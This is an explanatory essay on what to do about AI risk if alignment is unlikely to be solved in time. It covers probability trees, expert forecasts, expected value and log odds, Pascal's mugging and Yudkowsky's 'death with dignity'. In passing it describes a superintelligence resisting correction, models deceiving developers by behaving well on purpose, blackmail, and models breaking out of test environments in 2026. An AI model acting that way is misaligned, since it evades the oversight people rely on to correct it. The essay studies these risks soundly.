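# What to do about AI risk if alignment will probably not be solved in time

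## What it means to expect alignment to fail

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and many researchers, including some at those companies, expect it to arrive before anyone knows how to align it. What should a person, a company or a government do differently if nobody is likely to solve alignment in time?

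Solving alignment "in time" means solving it before anyone builds a superintelligence. When a chatbot turns out to flatter its users, the company retrains it, and the chatbot can't stop the company. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would have a reason to resist correction, because correction would get in the way of those aims, and it would be better at resisting than people would be at correcting it. An alignment method discovered a year later would then be of little use.

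The chance of success is the probability that someone solves alignment before anyone builds superintelligence. It can fall even while alignment research is going well, if superintelligence is approaching faster than a solution is. Delaying superintelligence can raise it without any speedup in alignment research.

### Four claims and a probability tree

Pessimism about AI usually bundles four claims together:

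- Alignment is hard.
- Nobody will solve it in time.
- Someone will build superintelligence anyway.
- A misaligned superintelligence will kill or disempower everyone.

Many people hold some of these views and reject the rest. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit long known for its pessimism, wrote in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that it was "flatly false" that his gloom came from thinking the problem extraordinarily difficult technically. He said much of it came from seeing almost nobody work on the parts he thought central. According to Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell holds the related view that safe AI is possible but that companies will not get there without regulation.

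Others reject a later step in the argument from unsolved alignment to everyone's death. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can create superintelligence. If that is right, the alignment problem could stay unsolved forever without anyone dying as a result. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel interviews Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Kokotajlo thinks that without a substantial slowdown, people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs within a couple of years, but he does not think everyone will probably be dead by then.

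A small probability tree with invented numbers shows how much these distinctions matter. Suppose the chance of solving alignment within some fixed period, say thirty years, is only 10%. If nobody solves it, suppose there is a 70% chance that someone builds superintelligence anyway and, if they do, a 60% chance that it kills everyone.

| Path | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone solves alignment first | 10% | Survival |
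| Nobody solves it, and nobody builds superintelligence | 90% × 30% = 27% | Survival |
| Nobody solves it, someone builds superintelligence, and it leaves people alive | 90% × 70% × 40% ≈ 25% | Survival, quite possibly without control |
| Nobody solves it, someone builds superintelligence, and it kills everyone | 90% × 70% × 60% ≈ 38% | Extinction |

The chance of survival is about 62%, six times the chance of success. The top row is a little optimistic, since people could still do terrible things with an aligned system. The two figures are close only if the later forks are nearly certain. With a 98% chance that someone builds superintelligence and a 99% chance that it kills everyone, the chance of survival falls to 13%, just above the 10% chance of success.

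Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, starts from a position close to that one, but he sets a much lower bar for "alignment" than most people do. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he wrote that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", and that he would accept a powerful system with a less than even chance of killing a billion people. By that standard, a world in which people live on under an indifferent superintelligence counts as a success, so his odds can't be compared directly with those of people who set a higher bar.

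### Why the estimate might be low

*AGI Ruin*, first posted in June 2022, is a list of difficulties that much of the later argument refers back to. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) Yudkowsky builds it on two constraints. The first is that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time a system runs at a level where a misaligned one would kill everyone. They may learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but they can't correct a mistake made at that level. The second is that they face a deadline, because computer chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He estimated that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. If the big developers all held back, they would only postpone the deadline.

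He thinks either constraint alone would make the problem terrifyingly hard by historical standards, but he does not call it impossible. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to doubt that developers can make an alignment method reliable by practising on weaker systems. Developers train a model by letting it act, scoring the result and adjusting the model to score better. They cannot do this with actions that would kill the people doing the scoring, so any good behaviour has to carry over from safe training conditions to dangerous ones that the model has never met. Some problems may also stay hidden until late. For example, a model has to be fairly capable before it can deceive its developers by behaving well on purpose.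 If deception appears about halfway through the sequence of problems, half of the problems will first appear after it has begun.

Another problem is the gap between what training rewards and what a system ends up wanting. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who reproduced, yet humans invented contraception. Yudkowsky expects something similar from machine learning. Training corrects a model's false beliefs about the world because they lead to bad predictions, but a model with the wrong goal can score perfectly well as long as that goal leads to the same behaviour as the right one. His central conclusion is therefore that capabilities will carry over to new situations further than alignment will.

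None of this rested on experiments with models like today's, which did not exist in 2022. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has worked with such models and is worried for narrower reasons. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned. He had also become less worried that a model might turn out misaligned merely from learning to predict text. He gave that danger a 5–10% chance of being catastrophic in early 2024 and a 1–5% chance by late 2025.

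Hubinger worries that developers have so far met only the easy versions of the problem. People can still review what a model did and tell whether it misbehaved, which gives developers accurate feedback to use in training. Developers will lose that feedback once the work becomes too complicated for people to follow. The misaligned models that researchers have caught were also easy to catch, because their bad reasoning appeared in plain text. His largest worry is training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, because these tasks reward a system for gaining money and influence. In 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from such training at 20–25%, and as of November 2025 he thought too little of it had been done to learn much either way.

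By September 2026, Hubinger was blunter. After his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned publicly, Hubinger backed Coxon's account of the danger. He posted that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...", and that it was not clearly on track to have one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, agreed in a personal capacity, saying that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). These statements are better evidence than most about the chance of success, because both men work on the problem daily and their employer gains nothing obvious from the admission.

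In the same posts, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. That outcome requires several things to go wrong in succession, so his estimate doesn't imply that he gives alignment a nearly 90% chance of success. Suppose there is an 80% chance that nobody solves alignment in time, a 50% chance that someone then builds superintelligence within the decade, and a 30% chance that it kills everyone. Multiplied together, these give a 12% chance of extinction. Someone could therefore share Hubinger's estimate and still think alignment is four times as likely to fail as to succeed.

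How much time remains is a separate question, and news in late 2026 suggested it was less than forecasters had thought. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought forward the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. From this, they calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of reaching that multiplier by November below 4%.

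All of the forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. They also say that companies are not on track to align the automated researcher, let alone the AI systems it builds.

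Lifland and colleagues wrote the update in a hurry and warn that the modelling may contain errors. Their simpler extrapolations range from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and much depends on METR's figure, which METR would not be surprised to see anywhere between 1.3 and 3. Still, success would be likely on this schedule only if someone went from no plan to a working method in a year or two.

### Those who reject the premise

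Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, shares much of the outlook of *AGI Ruin* and replied to it within weeks. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) grants that AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, that there may be no clear warning, and that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try. But Christiano disputes the claim that developers can learn little before that try, which he says Yudkowsky wrongly infers from the need to get it right the first time.

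Christiano's test case is deception, which he thinks researchers can study in advance, in models too weak to do harm. Failing to solve it would kill everyone regardless of the other problems on the list, but solving it would let researchers go on to study the rest, so the hidden half of the problems adds less to the danger than it seems to. He also expects capabilities to rise gradually, with developers training their models all the way up, so that no model has to go from safe conditions to lethal ones in a single jump. He expects AI to speed up alignment research long before it could overpower people. He prefers the comparison with animal breeding to the one with evolution. He thinks people bred over generations for friendliness, by breeders who were watching for it, would quite likely turn out friendly, at least within the current range of human behaviour.

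Christiano objected to confidence that alignment will fail, but he did not conclude that alignment is easy. He argued that the world had spent very little effort on the problem, so "we mostly don't know how hard the problem is", and that one small institute's failed attempts were weak evidence. Four years later, in November 2026, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%, speaking as a private citizen although he now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He gave superintelligence a one in three chance of arriving in that year if the industry does not slow. He gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AIs will work out the answer while improving themselves (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

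Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the theory more thoroughly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case. The three are founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI and so has a stake in the matter. They mainly object that the theory makes no predictions that anyone could check before superintelligence exists. Friendly behaviour in today's models does not count against it, because a hostile model might act friendly. They reply that by this reasoning a colleague who brings biscuits to the office might be a poisoner. The bad behaviour the book cites, such as blackmail or antisemitic rants, seems to them to be human vice learned from human text rather than anything alien.

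They also dispute the comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Training adjusts every parameter of the network directly, so they think it is more like upbringing, which is fairly predictable. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, will probably condemn it. They also see no sharp line between systems too weak to matter and systems too strong to stop. Microsoft is hard to shut down but cannot take over the world, and they argue that AI systems will spend time at a similar stage, when developers can find and fix faults. They attribute the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 to this process.

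The charge of unfalsifiability seriously weakens claims of near-certain doom, but it does less to weaken a moderate estimate like Hubinger's. If the trouble begins only when people can no longer check a model's work, then good behaviour before that point is weak evidence either way. This makes the theory hard to test, as Barnett and colleagues complain, but not false, and their own evidence of steady improvement comes entirely from work that people can still check. The record has also worsened since they wrote. Marks points to models from several developers that broke out of secure test environments and into real companies in 2026, though no one had asked them to. These incidents fall far short of a plot to kill everyone, but they don't fit a record of steady improvement.

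Erdil, one of the three, told Patel in November 2026 that he sees a 10–20% chance of a runaway acceleration of AI research within three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They agreed that either probability is high enough to justify a sensible plan.

Some specialists have become more optimistic. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer reports both this change and a caution from Jan Leike of Anthropic that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models were not yet really superhuman.

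### The candidate strategies

Someone who thinks alignment will probably not be solved in time, or that there is a substantial chance it won't be, can choose among several responses, which intervene at different points in how events could unfold. A pause stops frontier AI development for a set time so that alignment research can catch up, while a halt stops it until developers meet stated conditions. MIRI, which used to work mainly on the technical problem of alignment, now campaigns for a halt. A pivotal act is an action by which one group, perhaps using its own AI, removes the danger that others will build misaligned superintelligence. Risky bets are plans that will probably fail but might succeed completely, and they appeal to people who expect the ordinary course to fail.

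Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" is more of an attitude than a plan. It means judging each action by how much it improves humanity's odds of survival, however low those odds are. "Playing to your outs", a phrase from card games, means looking for developments that would still let the losing side win and preparing to use them. Incremental risk reduction covers measures that each make catastrophe somewhat less likely without solving alignment in general. Damage limitation means trying to make the outcome less bad if alignment fails.

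## What extra effort is worth when the chance of success is low

A research programme that raises the chance of success from 1% to 2% is worth as much as one that raises it from 50% to 51%, because each has a one in a hundred chance of turning failure into success. So the first is not a waste of money just because alignment will almost certainly fail anyway.

This follows from expected value theory, the standard account of how to choose under uncertainty. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. If success is better than failure by an amount V, an action that raises the chance of success by Δp adds V × Δp to the expected value, whatever the starting probability.

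V depends on what happens if alignment fails. In the probability tree with invented numbers, people had a 58% chance of surviving without a solution, so each extra percentage point of success added only 0.42 points to the chance of survival. In the version where the later branches were nearly certain to go badly, each point added 0.97. Someone who is more pessimistic about what follows a failure therefore has more reason to work on alignment, as long as each point of success takes the same effort to gain.

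The effort needed to raise the chance of success by one percentage point may depend on how high the chance already is. A low chance is not in itself a reason to give up, but it matters a great deal if it makes each further point harder to gain.

### Odds and the logistic curve

The odds of success are the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99, and a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and one more bit doubles the odds. Doubling the odds is nearly the same as doubling the probability when the probability is small, but not when it is large:

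| Chance of success | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

If x is the log odds in natural logarithms, the probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This is the logistic curve, an S-shape that flattens at both ends. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a 50% chance and about 0.01 at a 1% chance. A small gain in log odds therefore raises the probability about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1%.

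If each unit of effort adds the same amount to the log odds of success, effort raises the probability of success very little near the bottom of the logistic curve, where Yudkowsky places humanity. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disagrees in *Success without dignity* (2023). He thinks AI could still go many different ways, that extra effort matters most in such a situation, and that "we aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve".

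Why would effort buy log odds at a steady price? One simple model gives exactly that result. Suppose alignment research has to reach some level of quality T, and nobody can predict quite how good it will be. Let the uncertainty follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal one, with centre m and spread s. The log odds of clearing the bar are then (m − T)/s. Work that raises m by one unit adds 1/s to the log odds, however high the bar is. (The same picture of a bar to clear also lies behind the case for risky bets.)

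The model doesn't specify how much effort a unit of quality takes, and it assumes a particular probability distribution for the uncertainty. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014) instead considers problems that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty they can't estimate even to the nearest factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a precise description of human values. It proposes treating every doubling of total effort, within some plausible range, as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. If success might take as little effort as a or as much as b, the chance of success after effort z is log(z/a)/log(b/a).

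Suppose, for instance, that alignment might take anything from a thousand to ten million researcher-years, and that each doubling of effort within that range adds the same amount to the chance of success, about 7.5 percentage points. Going from one thousand to two thousand researcher-years takes a thousand more, while going from one million to two million takes a million more for the same gain. On this model, an extra researcher-year adds the most at the low end of the range, where the chance of success is lowest.

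The two models give a pessimist opposite advice, and which one fits better depends on why the pessimist expects failure. If it is because few people have seriously tried, as Christiano argued in 2022, Cotton-Barratt's model fits better. If it is because known obstacles will take decades to clear, his model fits less well, since the minimum effort that might be enough is far more than the world will put in before superintelligence arrives. Cotton-Barratt notes that the pattern he describes does not hold when the minimum is known. He also assumes that the problem has a solution. If it might not, he says, the value of working on it should be multiplied by the chance that it does.

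*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* applies the same model to a mistake people make when recruiting. They say that the world is not quite on track to solve a problem and that a determined push would solve it, as if they knew how hard it was. Suppose again that the problem could require anywhere from a thousand to ten million researcher-years, and that a push would increase the world's total effort by 20%. Someone sure that the total would otherwise fall 10% short would expect the push to solve the problem. Someone unsure across the whole range should expect it to raise the chance of success by about two percentage points.

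The correction also applies to pessimists, who might otherwise conclude that extra effort is useless. Given the same range of uncertainty, a 20% increase in effort still adds two percentage points to the chance of success when the best guess is that alignment needs ten times the effort it will get. The essay recommends "moderate fatalism", which means expecting that one's own contribution probably won't decide the outcome, while thinking that the small chance that it will is worth the effort.

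### When the difficulty is uncertain

Many pessimists are unsure which of several quite different situations they are in. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale, on which alignment might be as hard as building the steam engine, the Apollo programme, or settling P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science. He doesn't expect failure in the steam-engine case, gives substantial weight to the Apollo case, and is somewhat sceptical of the P versus NP case.

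Spreading credence in this way changes what effort is worth. Suppose a pessimist has 80% credence in a nearly hopeless world, where the chance of success is 0.1%, and 20% credence in an even world, where it is 50%. One bit in the nearly hopeless world raises the chance there to 0.2%, which is worth 0.08 percentage points after weighting by the 80%. One bit in the even world raises the chance there to 66.7%, which is worth 3.3 points after weighting by the 20%. So a bit is worth about 40 times as much in the even world, although the pessimist thinks that world is only a quarter as likely.

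The pessimist's overall chance of success is about 10%, but that figure doesn't show how the chance differs between the two worlds. Someone who looked up 10% in the table would expect one bit to add 8.2 percentage points, but one bit in each world actually adds only 3.4.

A pessimist who isn't certain should therefore lean towards work that would help if the outcome could go either way. With these numbers, that holds until their credence in the nearly hopeless world passes 99.4%. The case for this is much weaker if the chance of success in that world is 1% instead of 0.1%, because the ratio then drops from about 40 to about 4.

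The comparison can also reverse when one action adds many bits at once. A halt that raised the chance of success in the nearly hopeless world from 0.1% to 10% would add almost seven bits there. It would raise the overall chance by 7.9 percentage points, more than twice the gain from one bit in the even world. MIRI's campaign for a halt makes sense by this reasoning, if a halt is possible.

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel made a similar argument in a 2023 talk, which Alexander Saeri wrote up as *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI*. He described three scenarios. In the "bumper" scenario, things will almost certainly go well whatever anyone does, like a bowling ball in a lane with raised sides. In the "shipwreck" scenario, disaster is almost certain whatever anyone does. In the "tightrope" scenario, careful action can prevent disaster. Garfinkel advised people to act mostly as if they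 were on the tightrope, however unlikely that is, because nothing they do matters in the other two scenarios.

That advice is good for choosing between ways of working on AI risk, but less good for deciding whether to work on it at all, because then the probability of being on the tightrope matters. If it is one in a million, the same effort would achieve more in almost any other good cause. The three scenarios also leave out everything in between. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a reply to Hubinger, argues that people could still fail at an easy problem and die as a result. At a 90% chance of success, one bit adds 4.7 points, nearly 50 times what it adds at 0.1%, so optimists also have reason to keep working.

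### Log odds as a goal

Some people go further and treat log odds as the thing to aim for. Yudkowsky's "dignity", for example, is a contribution to humanity's log odds of survival. Log odds are a convenient unit because people who disagree about the odds can still agree on how much a piece of work has improved them. Suppose two thieves learn one digit of a safe's combination, which one thinks has three digits and the other thinks has ten. They disagree about their chance of guessing the rest, but they agree that it is ten times what it was, a gain of about 3.3 bits. Similarly, someone who starts at 80% and someone who starts at 1% might agree that a research result is worth one bit, which would move the first to 89% and the second to 2%.

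For options whose effects are certain, it makes no difference whether people rank them by probability or by log odds, because one always rises with the other. The difference appears when an option's effect is uncertain and someone takes an average. Compare a plan that gives a sure 2% chance of success with a gamble that has even odds of leaving the chance at 0.1% or raising it to 5%:

| Option | Average probability | Average log odds |
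|---|---|---|
| Sure 2% | 2% | −5.6 bits |
| Even gamble between 0.1% and 5% | 2.55% | −7.1 bits |

The gamble is more likely to end in success, but a certain 2% has higher average log odds. Someone who maximised average log odds would choose the 2% and give up more than a fifth of the chance of success they could have had. They would do so because the fall from 2% to 0.1% is over four bits on the log-odds scale, while the rise from 2% to 5% is less than a bit and a half. But the fall lowers the chance of survival by only 1.9 percentage points, while the rise increases it by 3.

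Above 50%, the distortion reverses. Average log odds are higher for a 50/50 gamble between 95% and 99.9% than for a guaranteed 98%, although the gamble's average probability is lower, at 97.45%.

Maximising average log odds can even make knowledge look harmful. Suppose a test would reveal whether the chance of success is 0.1% or 5%, and the two are equally likely. Before the test, the chance is 2.55%, which is −5.3 bits in log odds. After the test, the log odds will average −7.1 bits. A person who maximised average log odds would therefore choose to avoid the test, even though its result could help them choose a better plan.

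The remedy is to average the probabilities first and then convert the average to log odds, which gives the same ranking as using probability.

Estimates of risk can contain the same mistake. *Dissolving AI risk* combined forecasts of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI by taking their geometric mean, which for small probabilities is almost the same as averaging log odds, and got about 1.6%. But it also found a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35%. That possibility alone adds more than 2.6 percentage points to the overall probability, so 1.6% must be too low as a betting probability.

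### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Expected value theory becomes hard to believe when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes are enormous. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a little money and promises in return to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in the seventh dimension. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if there is any chance that the promise is true, the stranger can keep promising more until the expected value of paying is positive. Some people suspect that the case for working on AI risk is a Pascal's mugging, with the whole future of humanity as the enormous stake.

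A few philosophers accept the conclusion of the thought experiment. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) calls it Fanaticism, the view that for any tiny probability and any modest good, there is some prize so large that the tiny chance of it is better than the modest good for certain. In the paper's example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria or fund speculative research that has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Under Fanaticism, funding the research is better, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

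Wilkinson admits that this sounds absurd but argues that rejecting it is worse. One of his arguments starts with saving one life for certain. Swapping that for a 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives seems an obvious improvement. So does the next swap, which again lowers the chance very slightly and raises the number of lives enormously. After about 14 million swaps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If every swap is an improvement, this final gamble must be better than saving one life for certain.

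Anyone who rejects Fanaticism has to accept that, at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight drop in its probability. Wilkinson concedes that this may look like a minor drawback, but he thinks other consequences are harder to accept. For example, if extra lives count for less as the total grows, the right choice today can depend on how many people lived well in ancient Egypt.

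The usual alternative is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Petra Kosonen describes several versions in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring anything less likely than one in 10,000, which was roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day. The mathematician Condorcet proposed one in 144,768. More recently, the philosopher Bradley Monton suggested one in two quadrillion, but he allows people to vary the figure within reason.

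Kosonen finds a problem with each way of applying a threshold below which chances are ignored. The simplest version depends on how finely people divide up the possibilities. A pandemic that wipes out humanity this century is a serious risk, but the chance of it happening in any particular hour is tiny, so someone who considered each hour separately could ignore the risk entirely. The simplest version also treats a tiny chance of a prize as no better than no chance at all. A subtler version avoids both problems by ranking the outcomes and ignoring only the very best and the very worst, but someone who follows it can end up paying for things they could have kept for free.

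Another argument for ignoring tiny probabilities is that nobody knows what they are. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that the available evidence is usually too coarse to give very unlikely outcomes a definite probability, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round their probabilities down to zero. This seems a better reason than that they fall below a fixed threshold, since nobody could determine, with any amount of evidence, whether the chance that the mugger is honest is one in a trillion or one in a quintillion.

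These arguments give little support to ignoring a 1% chance that alignment will succeed, which is a hundred times Buffon's threshold. Wilkinson cites experiments in which people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss, and calls treating such chances as zero "clearly foolish". A pessimist also doesn't consider the catastrophe itself unlikely. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, concludes that even people who discount very small probabilities should still care about the long-term future, partly because estimates of the risk to humanity are far above any sensible threshold.

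Gregory Lewis argues in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022) that worries about Pascal's mugging don't apply to chances of one in a million or higher, because people act on such chances all the time. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and such failures very rarely cause an airliner to crash. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off, and most people think this is sensible.

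Readers objected that airlines have records of millions of flights, while estimates of AI risk are close to guesswork. Lewis agreed but preferred to account for that doubt in the estimate itself. Someone who finds AI risk outlandish can divide the estimate by a hundred or more, but should then take the lower figure seriously.

### One person's share

All these figures concern humanity's chance of success. For someone choosing a career, the relevant figure is the chance that one person's work will decide the outcome, which is far smaller. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* offers some rough models for estimating it in microdooms, or one-in-a-million chances of existential catastrophe. If expanding the field from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by ten percentage points, and everyone contributed equally, each new person would avert about ten microdooms. In another model, a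 field of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 points, with diminishing returns, and the next person to join would avert 49 microdooms.

The essay calls its own models extremely naive, and their results depend almost entirely on the assumed cut in risk. If a field of 10,000 people would lower the risk by one percentage point, the first model gives one microdoom per person. The size of the field also matters. The second model gives 49 microdooms if 350 people are already at work, but 5 if there are 3,500.

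The essay also gives an average of 286 microdooms for each person already in the field, which it gets by dividing a ten-point cut in risk among 350 people. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* pointed out that a newcomer would add less than the average, because a field of 500 people probably has much more than half the chance of averting disaster that a field of 1,000 has.

A career that averts between 10 and 49 microdooms has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing doom. That is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's. Someone who followed Buffon could accept that humanity has a real chance and still conclude that the chance of their own work making the difference was too small to matter.

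Kosonen considers this the strongest of the arguments from small probabilities, and she responds with an example. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and 100,000 crews can each fire a missile at it, at a small cost. Each missile has a one in 20,000 chance of hitting it. (The numbers are added here to her example.) If every crew fires, the chance of at least one hit is over 99%. If every crew ignores chances below one in 10,000, nobody fires and the asteroid hits Earth. A rule for ignoring small chances is a bad rule if it can't deal with such cases. If it deals with them by considering the whole group's chance of success, it no longer gives anyone a reason to ignore AI risk, because the group's chance isn't tiny.

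With eight billion people alive, averting one microdoom (a one-in-a-million chance of extinction) saves 8,000 lives in expectation, without counting anyone born later. A career that averts even a few microdooms would therefore be worthwhile for the sake of people who already exist. This argument doesn't need astronomical stakes, unlike Pascal's mugging, in which the mugger has to keep raising the promised reward to make up for its improbability.

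A more practical worry is that the work might do harm. One of Lewis's commenters suggested testing Pascalian arguments by asking whether the same reasoning supports the opposite action equally well. The argument for safety research can fail that test if the research also helps companies build more powerful systems. Suppose a project has a 55% chance of averting ten microdooms and a 45% chance of causing ten. Its expected benefit is one microdoom averted, a tenth of what its supporters might claim. If they have overestimated the chance of success by just over five percentage points, the project does more harm than good on average.

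## How to think and behave under long odds: "death with dignity" and "playing to your outs"

People can accept that small chances are worth working for and still find it hard to keep working when failure looks almost certain. Desperation can also make bad plans look good. Yudkowsky tried to address both problems in a post on 1 April 2022 announcing a new MIRI strategy called "Death With Dignity". He wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment, that nobody else was going to, and that doubling humanity's chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". He suggested that people stop pinning their hopes on survival and try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

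### What dignity means and what it is for

Yudkowsky measures dignity in bits of log odds of survival, so pursuing it means trying to make survival more likely. When an imaginary questioner in the post asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, Yudkowsky answers that this is ridiculous.

He also relies on the ordinary meaning of "dignity". He expected Chris Olah's research into how neural networks work to produce, at best, a speculative warning that some company's system might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers would carry on anyway, because the warning was uncertain and their rivals were close behind. But he thought humanity would die with more dignity if someone gave the warning than if nobody could. He felt the same about MIRI's own failure, because alignment might have turned out to be easy for anyone who made a serious effort,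 and somebody had to make that effort to find out.

One reader suggested that the idea of dignity is useful, even if it only means better odds, because people can recognise dignified conduct more reliably than they can estimate tiny probabilities. Someone comparing two plans may put the chance of survival at about zero under both, yet still be able to tell that one is saner and more careful. That judgement is a useful guide if it tracks differences in the odds that are too small to estimate.

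The reframing also gives people a goal they can reach. Someone who cares only about victory has a strong motive to believe it is likely, which Yudkowsky wanted to remove. He said he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he put the chance of survival at around 50%, where extra effort matters most. He had since become more pessimistic and was easing off a little. He granted that enough bits would add up to survival but told readers not to count on it, because surprises in unfamiliar engineering seldom help. A rocket whose designers have misunderstood something basic explodes rather than reaching its target on half the fuel.

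The date confused people, and Yudkowsky encouraged the confusion. When the last questioner asks whether the whole post is an April Fool's joke, he replies that of course it is, then adds that readers must decide by working out what is true. A colleague at MIRI later explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares approved, that only the title and that last answer were jokes. MIRI had not made pessimism its policy, and its staff disagreed about the odds. The five MIRI researchers who answered the colleague's survey a year earlier put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The "0%" was also rounded, and the colleague would have been shocked if Yudkowsky's real estimate were as low as one in a billion.

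### "We're dead anyway, so assume it works"

Much of the post is an attack on one argument, which tempts people who have a clever scheme and few other hopes. It runs as follows:

1. Unless my scheme can work, everyone will die whatever I do.
2. So my choices matter only if it can work.
3. I should therefore do whatever would be best if it can work.
4. So I should assume that it can, and ignore arguments that it can't.

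This reasoning is nearly right in some card games. In Magic: The Gathering, two players use spells and creatures to wear down each other's life points. A strategy guide from its publisher, Wizards of the Coast, describes a losing player who can be saved only by drawing a card called End Hostilities. The player can prepare for that card, for example by holding back a creature, or play normally. If the card doesn't come, they lose either way. If it does, they will probably win if they prepared and probably lose if they didn't. Preparing can't make the outcome worse, so the player should act as if the card is coming, however unlikely it is.

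The example depends on there being no other way to win. Suppose instead that a desperate scheme needs some assumption that has a 1% chance of being true, and that ordinary work has a small chance of success either way (the numbers are invented):

| Option | Success if the assumption is true | Success if it is false | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desperate scheme | 50% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary work | 10% | 1% | 1.09% |

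The scheme is five times as good as ordinary work if the assumption is true, but less than half as good overall. To defend the scheme, a supporter has to show that ordinary work is almost useless when the assumption is false, which with these numbers means a chance of success below about 0.4%.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that people don't survive by betting on one specific miracle. He expects that, in the worlds where humanity survives, people faced how bad things were and kept improving their chances until something went better than anyone had predicted. They could then take advantage of it because they had the resources and were thinking clearly. People are more likely to benefit from some unknown piece of luck than from the particular one they have chosen to assume.

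Yudkowsky also warns that such assumptions accumulate. Suppose someone assumes that superintelligence is ten years away, then that their favourite theory of alignment is correct, that the leading company will adopt it, that its rivals will hold back, and that governments will not interfere. If each assumption has a 20% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only 0.03%. Each new assumption seems to do little harm, because the person is already planning as if the earlier ones were true. He says that even if the argument did justify betting everything on an improbable assumption, it could do so only once, and the people who use it don't keep track of how many such assumptions they have made.

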